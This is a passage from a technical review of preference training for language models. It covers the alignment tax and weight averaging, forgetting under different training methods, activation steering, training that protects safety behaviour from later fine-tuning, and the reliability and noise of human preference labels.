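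Averaging also beat mixing in pretraining data on common sense and translation, though not on reading comprehension. The researchers mixed in up to four times as much pretraining text as preference data. That maximum was 1.6 billion tokens, about 0.1% of OpenLLaMA's 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens, and they suspect that so small a sample covers some abilities poorly. Many developers can't use this method because the makers of most open models don't release the pretraining data.

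Lin and colleagues use a simplified classifier to explain why the average of two sets of weights can work as a model. The classifier relies on n features, each of which sometimes fails. If two models perform similar tasks using entirely different features, their average behaves like one model with 2n features, which are less likely to fail together. Averaging gains nothing if the models use the same features or if the tasks have nothing in common.

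The early layers of a language model do similar work for every task, such as representing words, so if this account is right, averaging should help most there. The researchers tested this by splitting the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaging one block at a time. Averaging only the first block raised both the reward and the benchmark scores, as it also did for models trained with PPO and DPO.

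They then gave each block its own ratio while holding the mean ratio at α. They sampled about 2,000 high-reward responses from the tuned model and chose the ratios that made the averaged model most likely to produce them. Three blocks worked slightly better than six or nine, probably because more ratios let the search increase reward by reducing retention. The table gives results for two open models that other developers had already tuned on preferences, with α = 0.2 recommended for general use. The win rate is against GPT-4, with GPT-4 as the judge.

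| Model | Win rate (%) | Reading (F1) | Common sense (%) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| After layer-wise averaging | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| After layer-wise averaging | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

The changes are small, but all are improvements. Without scores from before preference training, we can't tell from the table how much of the tax remains, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that averaging does not remove all of it. The recommended ratio of α = 0.2 is surprising because, under the formula above, it keeps only a fifth of the change that preference training made to the weights. If the reported figure follows the formula, training had changed the weights much more than was needed to reach these models' win rates.

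### Does on-policy data protect a model when the reward is learned?

In Lin and colleagues' main experiment, the model still forgot even though it sampled fresh answers in every round. A similar variant of supervised training removed most of the forgetting for Chen and colleagues. Lin and colleagues' result counts against the simplest version of the argument for transfer, which is that on-policy training causes little forgetting whatever the reward, because each update only shifts probability among responses the model already produces.

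The type of reward could account for the difference. Picking the best of 32 responses, each already the best of 32 originals, is the same as picking the best of 1,024 originals. Ten ideal rounds would amount to picking the best of 32¹⁰, or about 10¹⁵, originals, for which the usual best-of-N formula gives a KL of up to about 34 nats. But if a checker marks responses only right or wrong, and the original model is right half the time, one round would make nearly every response correct at a KL of just 0.69 nats. After that, the responses would tie, and selection would no longer favour any of them.

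Real fine-tuning falls well short of ten ideal rounds because the model imitates a limited sample each time. The two groups' results also come from different models, tasks and benchmarks. Lin and colleagues did not run a clean test, which would train one model on one set of prompts, first with a checker and then with a reward model, and compare forgetting at equal gains.

Their PPO runs offer weaker evidence on the same question. Reinforcement learning with a checkable reward mostly worked without a KL penalty, but these runs collapsed when β fell below 0.05, and the model suddenly refused to answer or stopped mid-sentence. However, the researchers noticed that the error of PPO's critic, the network that predicts future reward, jumped at about the same time, so unstable training could have caused the collapse regardless of the reward.

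A learned reward doesn't always change a model this much. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train Mistral-v0.1-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Automatic safety scorers graded the responses to 1,000 harmful prompts, and a helpfulness reward model graded those to 1,000 harmless ones. The researchers kept all rewards between 0 and 1 and tuned β to hold the KL near 0.1 nats per token.

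They also left out the step in standard GRPO that divides each group's score differences by their standard deviation. With that step, two responses scoring 0.90 and 0.92 change the model as strongly as two scoring 0 and 1. Without it, the effect shrinks as the scores converge, so the reward behaves more as if it had a ceiling. The table gives the model's scores on general benchmarks before and after the safety training, and again after later supervised training on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

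| Mistral-v0.1-Instruct | GSM8K | MMLU (exam questions) | IFEval (instructions) | HumanEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.5 | 55.0 | 39.6 | 28.7 |
| After safety training | 48.4 | 54.9 | 34.4 | 32.3 |
| After later training on GSM8K | 55.5 | 54.1 | 38.0 | 24.4 |

The safety training left exam knowledge intact. Instruction following fell by five points and mathematics by two, while coding improved by nearly four. The training used only 2,000 prompts and a fairly tight KL constraint, so this was a mild test, but it shows that a learned reward need not damage a model's general knowledge.

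#### Offline DPO

Whether DPO causes more forgetting than on-policy training depends on how the two are compared. Lin and colleagues found that rejection sampling consistently preserved more ability than DPO at equal reward. They warn that this comparison is unfair, because rejection sampling directly maximises the reward used in the comparison and DPO does not. They also report that DPO caused a smaller loss of ability than other RLHF algorithms, in agreement with earlier work.

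These findings are compatible if DPO changes the model less and also gains less reward. This is likely because the DPO model was trained for one pass over the data, at a tenth of the learning rate that rejection sampling used over its ten rounds. DPO may therefore cause less forgetting in an ordinary run but lose more ability per unit of reward gained. In Shenfeld and colleagues' chemistry experiment, SimPO, a related offline method, caused about as much forgetting as supervised training, but neither result isolates the effect of using a fixed dataset.

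### Lost knowledge and unexpressed knowledge

A lower benchmark score doesn't prove that a model has lost anything. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, scores fell most on reading comprehension and translation, which are graded by overlap with a reference text. If the correct answer is "1066" and the model writes a paragraph containing that date, its F1 score drops even though the answer is right. Common-sense questions have fixed options, which leave less room for this effect, but scores on them still fell after an initial rise. Format could therefore explain part of the drop in scores, but probably not all of it.

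Preference training can also make existing abilities easier to use. OpenAI describes InstructGPT's training as having "unlocked" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to elicit by prompting. It reports that this training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Labellers' choices partly support the claim that the abilities were already present. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few well-chosen examples. Those examples didn't change GPT-3's weights, so GPT-3 must already have had the ability they brought out.

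However, a model can lose a lot from a small amount of training. Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset also involves far less training than pretraining, yet Chen and colleagues' models lost tens of points from it.

In the Mistral results, one ability may have gone unused for a time rather than been lost. The instruction-following score dropped from 39.6 to 34.4 during safety training, then recovered to 38.0 after training on school mathematics. Math problems teach little about following instructions, so a change in the model's habits seems more likely than relearning, although differences of this size may be partly chance. Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison of internal representations is more direct evidence that reinforcement learning leaves knowledge in place, but their models learned from checkable rewards rather than human feedback.

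### Variety and calibration

Benchmarks of knowledge usually count correct answers, which can hide a loss of calibration. A reward difference of Δr between two answers adds Δr/β to the log-odds between them, by the formula for the best policy. Suppose a calibrated model answers 100 questions, giving one answer to each a 70% probability and a single alternative 30%, so that the more probable answer is right 70 times. Suppose also that the reward model always scores the more probable answer one point higher because it looks more plausible. With β = 0.5, tuning raises that answer's probability to about 95%. A sampled answer is now right 68% of the time, up from 58%, which looks like a gain in knowledge. A benchmark that takes the most probable answer gives 70% before and after tuning. But the model is now badly overconfident, because it gives a 95% probability to answers that are right 70% of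 the time.

In this example, the knowledge behind the original confidence is still there. The shift is the same for every question, so a developer who knows some of the answers could estimate and undo it. Undoing the shift is harder when the reward favours some kinds of answer over others, and impossible in practice once the probabilities are all nearly 0 or 1.

Human feedback may help a model express uncertainty in words. Ouyang and colleagues instructed their models to reply "I have no comment" when they weren't certain. The PPO models tended to give an uninformative answer rather than confidently state a falsehood, and GPT-3 was worse at this. The test doesn't measure calibration, since a model that declined every question would also avoid falsehoods, but it shows that a model's internal probabilities and the caution in its replies can change in different directions.

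Outputs can also become less varied, especially if labellers favour familiar wording. Sabbaghi and colleagues observed that a smaller β typically lowered entropy during safety training. They chose values that kept entropy roughly constant, so entropy need not collapse when a model is trained on a learned reward. Calibration could still have worsened, but they did not measure it.

### Steering without changing the weights

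Activation steering avoids forgetting in the literal sense because it never updates the weights. As a model processes text, each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. One common method records the activations for pairs of good and bad responses, subtracts the bad from the good in each pair, and averages the differences. The resulting vector points roughly from bad behaviour to good. Adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes pushes the output towards good behaviour.

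Preference labels can supply such pairs, and averaging gives some protection against random labelling errors. If a fraction e of the labels is reversed at random, the expected vector shrinks to 1 − 2e times its original length but keeps its direction. Averaging does not remove a bias that labellers share, so that bias changes the vector's direction.

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, worked out how the benefit and cost grow with the size s of the added vector. They measure behaviour B as the probability of an aligned response minus that of a misaligned one, so it runs from −1 to 1. If the vector separates the two kinds of response cleanly in the final layer, then

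$$B(s) \ge \tanh\big(k s + \operatorname{arctanh} B(0)\big)$$

where k depends on the model and on how cleanly the vector separates the responses. In terms of log-odds, the bound adds at least 2ks in favour of aligned responses. Preference tuning adds Δr/β, so s acts much like 1/β.

The cost falls on questions unrelated to the behaviour, for which Wolf and colleagues treat the vector as random noise. Noise raises the scores of some wrong answers and lowers those of others, so to a first approximation the effects cancel. But probability depends exponentially on the score. Raising one score by 0.5 multiplies its weight by 1.65, lowering another by 0.5 multiplies its weight by 0.61, and the average is 1.13 instead of 1. Wrong answers therefore gain weight overall, by an amount that grows with the square of the noise. Leaving out some constants, the probability P of a correct answer obeys

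$$P(s) \le \frac{P(0)}{P(0) + (1-P(0))\,(1 + c s^2)}$$

The table applies both formulas to a model that starts with 25% aligned responses and 90% correct answers, with k = 1 and c = 0.1 chosen for illustration.

| Vector size s | Aligned responses, at least | Correct answers, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 90% |
| 1 | 71% | 89% |
| 2 | 95% | 87% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 78% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 45% |

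A small vector produces most of the change in behaviour with little damage to the model. Making the vector large damages the model for almost no further benefit. The cost column gives only an upper limit on accuracy.

In their experiments, Wolf and colleagues steered pretrained models towards harmless and non-racist responses, and RLHF-trained models in the opposite direction. As predicted, alignment rose with vector size, and accuracy on knowledge questions and coding fell along the expected curve. They also cite earlier work in which steering reduced the success rate of adversarial prompts from 50% to under 15%, with some loss of helpfulness. Anthropic found similar trends in Claude 3 Sonnet, which they cite as well.

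Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so removing the vector restores the original model exactly. If accuracy falls under steering, the model therefore still has the knowledge but fails to express it. This is harder to establish after fine-tuning.

### When later training erases the preferences

Developers often fine-tune a model again after preference training, which can also make it forget what preference training taught it. In the Mistral experiment, later training on school mathematics lowered exam knowledge by less than one point, but coding fell by eight points and the model's refusals of harmful requests dropped sharply.

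Sabbaghi and colleagues try to prepare a model for this in advance. They assume that later training will produce some policy Q within a KL distance ρ of the current policy π, and they maximise the reward of the worst such Q. The worst case has a familiar form:

$$Q(y|x) \propto \pi(y|x)\,e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

This is the formula for the best RLHF policy with the sign of the reward reversed, so it multiplies the probability of bad responses instead of good ones. A smaller λ corresponds to a larger distance ρ. Substituting the worst case back into the problem gives a new objective, which replaces the average reward while the usual KL penalty to the reference model stays in place:

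$$\max_\pi\; -\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\big]$$

Suppose one policy earns a reward of 1 on 90% of its responses and 0 on the rest, while another earns 0.85 every time. Ordinary training favors the first because its average reward is higher, at 0.9. At λ = 0.2, the new objective scores the first policy at 0.45 and the second at 0.85, so it favors the second. The occasional bad responses matter because later training could make them common.

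The method, fine-tuning robust policy optimisation (FRPO), modifies GRPO without adding computation. In safety tests on Mistral and Qwen models, FRPO and GRPO initially reached similar safety scores. After supervised training on general instructions or mathematics, the FRPO models refused more harmful requests than the GRPO models and scored close to them on general benchmarks. Across 48 combinations of learning rate, data and other settings, the FRPO model kept a higher safety reward than the GRPO model.

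The clearest numbers come from an experiment with a checkable reward. Sabbaghi and colleagues used two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and FRPO, to raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, from 56.6% to about 73%. They then fine-tuned the resulting models on 25,000 coding examples. The GRPO model's MATH500 score fell to 42.3%, well below the original 56.6%, while the best FRPO model (λ = 2) scored 64.5%. Both scored about 62% on a coding benchmark. The mathematics reward included a small bonus for putting the final answer in the required format, so part of the drop could be due to forgotten formatting.

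The best λ was ten times smaller for safety than for mathematics. The theory's rule for choosing λ, dividing the standard deviation of the reward by √(2ρ), predicted both values fairly well. But the derivation uses KL over whole responses, while the calculation used KL per token, so the agreement is stronger evidence for the rule than for the theory behind it.

Later preference training can erode earlier preferences too. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained the safety-tuned Mistral models with GRPO on 15,000 general prompts, using a reward model for helpfulness. The responses grew longer, and the models gave more detailed answers to harmful requests. Models trained with a smaller λ stayed safer but improved less in helpfulness. The refusals weakened even though all this training was on-policy, because the reward favoured fuller answers.

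## How reliable are human preference labels?

Two people who compare the same pair of responses choose the same one about three times in four. In a small test, people who repeated their own comparisons after three days picked the same response about two times in three. People disagree for several reasons, and only some of these disagreements have a correct label, so these figures can't be read as error rates.

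### How often labellers agree

The most familiar figures come from the OpenAI projects described earlier. Stiennon and colleagues compared labellers' choices between summaries with their own choices, and Ouyang and colleagues measured how often the roughly 40 contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT agreed with each other. Human annotators also compared pairs of model responses to 300 prompts for *TaP* (2025), a method of generating preference data automatically.

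Few studies check whether labellers make the same choice when they judge a pair again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| Task | Whose choices | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
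| Better of two summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | Labellers and researchers | 77% |
| Better of two summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| Responses to customers' prompts (Ouyang and colleagues) | Labellers who produced the training data | 73% |
| Responses to customers' prompts (Ouyang and colleagues) | Labellers who produced none of it | 77% |
| Better of two responses (*TaP*) | Human annotators | Almost 80% |
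| Best of four continuations (Ziegler and colleagues) | Two researchers | About 60% |
| Better of two personal answers (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | Ten people with themselves | 68% |

The 60% looks much worse than the rest, but two people choosing at random among four options agree only 25% of the time, against 50% with two options. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement p_o with the agreement p_e expected by chance:

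$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa, which corrects agreement rates for chance, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement of 60% on a choice among four options gives a kappa of 0.47, and 73% on a choice between two options gives 0.46. By this measure, agreement between the two researchers in Ziegler and colleagues' test was about as high as agreement among the labellers in the other projects.

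Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every item belongs in one category. If two people each call 95% of items harmless at random, they agree on 90.5% of them, but kappa is zero. In an extreme case from *PairPref* (2026), two annotators agreed on all 400 judgements of whether a user's preference still held, but kappa was undefined because they had used only one category.

Agreement between annotators also depends on how the instructions are worded. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.80 for 10 annotators rating 650 items, which changed by 0.07 when the instructions were reworded. It cites an earlier study in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered kappa from 0.81 to 0.72, even though the annotators confirmed that the task was the same.

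Another common statistic is the share of items on which labellers disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) finds that annotators disagreed about the better response in 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2, a dataset of 12,000 response pairs with three to five annotators each. That count leaves out pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. The 24% figure is not comparable with those in the table, because adding annotators makes it more likely that at least one will dissent.

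Averages are much more consistent than single labels. For *LLMAdBench* (2026), people compared chatbot responses that contained advertising. When the researchers split the labels into random halves and estimated the overall preferences from each, the reliability was about 0.97. This doesn't show whether the average is right, because a bias shared by all the labellers would appear in both halves.

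### Why 75% agreement does not mean 25% errors

Suppose every pair has a better response, and each labeller independently picks the worse one with probability e. Two labellers disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so 75% agreement implies

$$2e(1-e) = 0.25, \qquad e \approx 0.15$$

About 15% of the labels are wrong, because every disagreement contains one correct label as well as one error.

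Labellers can show the same 75% agreement without making any errors. If 85% of people really prefer the first response and 15% the second, two people drawn at random agree 75% of the time, and both report their tastes correctly. Agreement would also be 75% if half of the pairs were so clear that everyone agreed, and the other half so close that people chose at random. The error rate could also be well above 15% if labellers tend to make the same mistakes, because two labellers who make the same mistake still agree.

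Asking the same people again helps to separate differences in taste from random error. People with firm but different tastes repeat their own choices, while people who err at random contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other. The 68% agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would result if each choice departed from a settled preference 20% of the time. If that rate were typical, slips and indecision, rather than differences in taste, could account for most disagreement between labellers.

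The test is too small to establish this. With 75 comparisons, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, without accounting for the fact that only ten people made them. The scale also included "about the same", so some participants whose answers didn't match may have switched to that option instead of reversing their choice. Participants repeated 74% of their "much better" choices and 59% of their "slightly better" ones. That gap could be chance, but it led the researchers to drop the slight preferences from their modelling, which left 291 of 821 judgements.

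Another repeat test suggests that people can disagree with each other even when each is consistent, so low agreement doesn't prove that individuals are unsure. Annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again in reverse order after a long delay, no rating moved by more than one point. Agreement between annotators was much weaker. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that suits ordered scales, was 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. However, allowing a one-point change is lenient on a five-point scale, and judging similarity is not the same as stating a preference.

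### Why labellers disagree

Slips are the simplest source of labelling errors. A labeller misreads a response or presses the wrong key, and would correct the label if shown it. Because a correct label exists, collecting more labels usually recovers it.

When a labeller makes a mistake for lack of expertise or time, a correct label still exists, at least if the question has a factual answer. But the labeller may repeat the mistake, and so may colleagues who lack the same knowledge. If Ziegler and colleagues' labellers did check for copying to save time, collecting more labels under the same pressure would not have helped, though longer sessions or labellers with more expertise might have.

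When people disagree because their tastes or values differ, each person has a correct label but the group does not. A majority vote shows which side is larger, but a developer who wants to represent both sides has to keep the distribution of labels. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, looked for such differences by asking 100 people to rate how harmful 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. People who had experienced more online toxicity tended to give higher ratings, and more educated people tended to give lower ones. But demographic and psychological traits explained only 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers allowed traits to interact, while features of the prompts explained 27%. The researchers describe the effect of traits as small but systematic. Unmeasured values could explain more of the variation, as could the other sources of disagreement.

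Labellers sometimes appear to disagree about values when they have only read the question differently. One labeller may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would give the same answers if asked again, so a repeat test would not detect the problem. Clearer instructions might resolve the disagreement.

Finally, people sometimes make up an answer on the spot. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of survey research to argue that this is common in preference data. They cite Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people's answers to the same policy question at different times were often almost uncorrelated. Converse called such answers non-attitudes, and there is no correct label to recover from them. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish them from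 constructed preferences, which people assemble from whatever the question brings to mind. Constructed preferences can be sincere, but they change with the question's wording, so a label is correct only for the wording the person saw.

### Similar items, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. PRISM contains people's scores, on a 100-point scale, for chatbot replies in their own conversations. PluriHarms contains scores for how harmful prompts are, not how good responses are. They used a language model's numerical representations of the prompts to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores were at least 15 points apart.

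By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The typical annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own similar pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. In an appendix robustness check at the same similarity threshold, 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%) were inconsistent, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

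Of the 136 such pairs in PRISM, only 65 had identical replies, so in more than half the person may have preferred one reply to the other rather than contradicted themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the set to 44 pairs with the same prompt, reply and model, and classified each by hand. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 confusion about the task and 1 a real but unsettled opinion. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later.

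The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. This follows largely from their method, since they used that label when they could think of no plausible preference about the content. They classified only inconsistent pairs, so the 57% share of non-attitudes doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole.

The PluriHarms pairs come from only seven pairs of prompts, which up to 100 people rated. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three of these pairs differed only in wording. On those three, a person's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. In the most extreme case, someone scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

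In the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be more harmful, so a gap between the two ratings could be correct. By the appendix's definitions, about 106 of the 240 inconsistent ratings were gaps of this kind, in the direction the researchers expected. (The main text defines the categories differently, but its definitions don't fit the totals.) Only 31 ratings showed a gap of more than 15 points in the opposite direction.

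Wording affected the scores for equivalent requests in two ways. For two requests about reverse-engineering software, 22% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart, but these differences cancelled out, leaving averages of 48 and 49. The reactor requests averaged 80 and 65, evidently because many people reacted to the wording in the same way. Collecting more ratings would not remove the gap between those averages.

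#### What happens when inconsistent raters are left out

To study the effect of filtering, Ghafouri and colleagues measured each rater's inconsistency in another way. They divided the variance of the rater's scores within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by the variance of random sets of that rater's scores. The more consistent half of raters scored prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. The researchers conclude that inconsistency makes harm judgements more lenient and does not merely add noise.

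But this measure also penalises people for distinguishing between mild and severe requests. Someone who scores a mild request about self-harm at 30 and a dangerous one at 90 has a high variance within the theme, while someone who gives both 95 has almost none. PluriHarms includes requests of varying severity by design, so some raters who appear inconsistent may be the more careful ones, while others may appear consistent only because they rate everything in a theme as severe.

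The paper's main text reports that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts, but the appendix doesn't support this headline figure. There, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and counted a score above 50 as harmful. Drawing only from consistent raters changed the majority label for 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from inconsistent raters changed it for 11 (7.3%). The headline figure probably adds these two results, which total 28 prompts, or 18.7%, although the paper doesn't give its denominator. If so, filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority label for 11.3% of prompts.

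Even this rate is probably higher than it would be in ordinary data, because Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts, where a small shift can flip the label. A flip also doesn't necessarily correct the label. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering improves a reward model.

### Does a 15-point gap show that no preference exists?

A 15-point gap is weak evidence on its own. Ghafouri and colleagues chose the threshold because it is about one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores. In a bell curve centred on zero, about 32% of values lie at least one standard deviation from zero, so the threshold would flag about a third of pairs even if everyone had a firm opinion and reported it with ordinary error.

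People can also use a scale differently from one day to the next without changing their minds. If someone scores one response at 70 on Monday and 85 on Thursday, but scores the other at 40 both times, the preference label stays the same. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that what matters for pairwise data is whether the choice flips, but neither of their datasets tests that directly.

Scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same greeting are much harder to explain as ordinary error. At least some of them did not come from a settled view of the reply, but the reason is unclear. The person may have had no opinion or moved the slider carelessly. The context may also have differed, since the matching didn't cover the earlier conversation. Ghafouri and colleagues argue against carelessness as a general explanation because people who pass attention checks also give inconsistent answers.

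Several repeats would help tell these explanations apart. An annotator who sometimes slips should give mostly similar scores with a few outliers, while the scores of one with no opinion should scatter. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, and estimate that a 5% rate adds $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. That is cheap, but 20 repeats can identify only very unreliable annotators, because the margin of error for someone who is 80% consistent is about 18 percentage points either way.

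### Labels that may shift with the labeller's state

A labeller's answers might also change with working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people under sustained stress come to prefer responses that validate feelings immediately and are slow to suggest practical help. If stress affects a fraction f of the labels and raises the chance of choosing such a response by δ, the average chance rises from p₀ to

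$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta$$

With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a 50 to 50 choice becomes 53 to 47 in favor of the validating response. A reward model that fits this split exactly scores that response 0.12 points higher than it otherwise would. At β = 0.1, the formula for the optimal policy implies that this increase multiplies the response's odds against the other one by about 3.3.

Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove the shift. The extra labels would also provide less information than the same number of independent labels, because people who share an employer, a schedule and distressing material may give correlated answers. If answers within each group of n labellers have correlation ρ, the effective number of independent labels is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 labels are equivalent to about 48 independent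 ones. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation among preference labellers.

Developers rarely publish labellers' working conditions or the order in which they saw material, so the proposed audit looks for traces of their stress in the finished model. It uses 200 prompts, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions, and cases on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. The auditor samples at least five responses to each prompt and measures features such as how early validation appears and the ratio of sentences that validate the user's feelings to sentences that redirect the user to help. The hypothesis predicts strong, early validation on the distressing prompts but not on the neutral ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk contrast this with general training for warmth, which they assume would affect all prompts similarly. This contrast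 is weak because a developer might deliberately train a model to respond more warmly to grief than to a factual question.

The paper's 30 September 2026 version reports no audit results from labellers or models. Its evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, not from preference comparisons. A planned pilot would test whether the measurements are reliable by applying them to three successive training stages of Tülu 3 8B, an open model. The pilot could not show an effect of human stress, because another model, GPT-4o, supplied the preference ratings for the newly generated comparisons in Tülu's DPO stage. Testing whether stress is the cause would require records of what each labeller had seen and chosen over time, or an experiment comparing choices made under neutral and stressful conditions.

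## What does random label noise do, and can the training loss correct for it?

Random labelling errors mostly weaken preference training. As long as each label is more likely to be right than wrong, a model trained on enough data still ranks the responses correctly, although fine-tuning changes it less than it should. With limited data, the model also learns some of the wrong labels. A developer who knows the error rate can correct the training loss for it, and this worked very well on a simple sentiment task. On dialogue and safety data with added errors, the correction helped only a little, and methods that give suspicious labels less weight did better.

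### How flipped labels change the learned scores

Suppose a careful labeller would prefer response y₁ to y₂ with probability P, but a slip flips the label with probability ε, whatever the responses contain. The dataset shows y₁ as the winner if the labeller prefers it and doesn't slip, or prefers y₂ and slips:

$$\tilde P = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P) = (1-2\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon$$

If each label is flipped with probability ε = 0.2, even a response that everyone prefers wins only 80% of the recorded comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't account for labeling errors, so a model fitted to these labels learns a reward gap of log(P̃/(1 − P̃)), where P̃ is the recorded win rate.

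| True reward gap | True chance of winning | Recorded chance (ε = 0.2) | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 5 | 99% | 80% | 1.36 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% | 1.39 |

The learned gap still grows with the true gap, so the ranking stays the same for any ε below one half. But the gap shrinks by a larger proportion when the preference is clear. A gap of 1 shrinks to 57% of its true size, and a gap of 5 shrinks to 27%.

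In the earlier three-response example, the true rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2. Noisy labels shrink the learned gaps to 0.57 between neighbours and 0.99 between A and C. No set of scores fits these gaps exactly, because the two gaps between neighbours add up to 1.14, not 0.99. If the dataset compares each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0, 0.52 and 1.04. At β = 1, the policy then gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.32, 0.32 and 0.36, compared with 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 with clean labels. Its average true reward falls from 1.35 to 1.04, and its KL divergence from the reference model falls from 0.32 to 0.09 nats. Lowering β to 0.52 would restore the clean policy in this example, so with unlimited data random noise acts much like a larger KL penalty.

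Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, observed this weaker steering when they used DPO to train GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews. With 10% or 30% of the labels flipped, the policy's KL grew more slowly over one pass through the data than it did with clean labels. But with 40% flipped, lowering β did not restore performance to the clean-label level, so shrinkage can't fully explain the harm from noise in a real dataset.

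Labellers may make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality. Im and Li (2026), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study this kind of uncertainty as well as plain mislabelling. They divide every reward gap by a number ω before applying the Bradley-Terry formula, so a larger ω brings the probability of each choice closer to 50%. The learned gaps are then the true gaps divided by ω, and dividing β by ω too would cancel the effect exactly. Errors on pairs where one response is clearly better are harder to undo because they shrink some gaps more than others.

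### Why limited data makes the problem worse

Randomly flipping a fraction ε of the labels shrinks their signal by a factor of 1 − 2ε but leaves the sampling error about as large as before. To estimate a preference equally well, a developer therefore needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. This factor is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20% and 25 at 40%. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same factor for a simplified policy trained with a corrected loss. If random mistakes caused all the disagreement between labellers, the flip rate would be about 15% and the factor about 2.

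This factor relies on the errors averaging out, but a large network can also fit them one by one. If each pair has only one label, the label alone doesn't show whether it is wrong. The DPO loss for a pair is −log σ(z), where the margin z is β times the difference between the two responses' log probability ratios. This loss keeps falling as z grows, so a network with enough capacity can lower its training loss by giving every pair, including the mislabelled ones, a large margin in the recorded order.

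DPO can overfit even when the labels are correct. If every labeller prefers the same response, the recorded probability is 1, and the Bradley-Terry gap that matches it is infinite. Reducing the loss on such a pair from 0.69 to 0.01 requires a margin of 4.6. At β = 0.1, the odds between the two responses must then change by a factor of e⁴⁶, or about 10²⁰. Further training pushes the rejected response's relative probability towards zero, whatever the value of β, so the penalty meant to keep the policy near the reference model loses its effect. RLHF with PPO is less prone to this, because the reward model's scores stay finite in practice and a separate KL penalty limits how far the policy moves to raise them.

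Two related methods change the loss. IPO replaces −log σ(z) with (z − ½)², which rises again if the margin z exceeds ½. SLiC uses max(0, 1 − z), which is zero for any margin above 1. Both remove the incentive to increase a pair's margin without limit, but they still train the model towards the wrong order when a pair is mislabelled.

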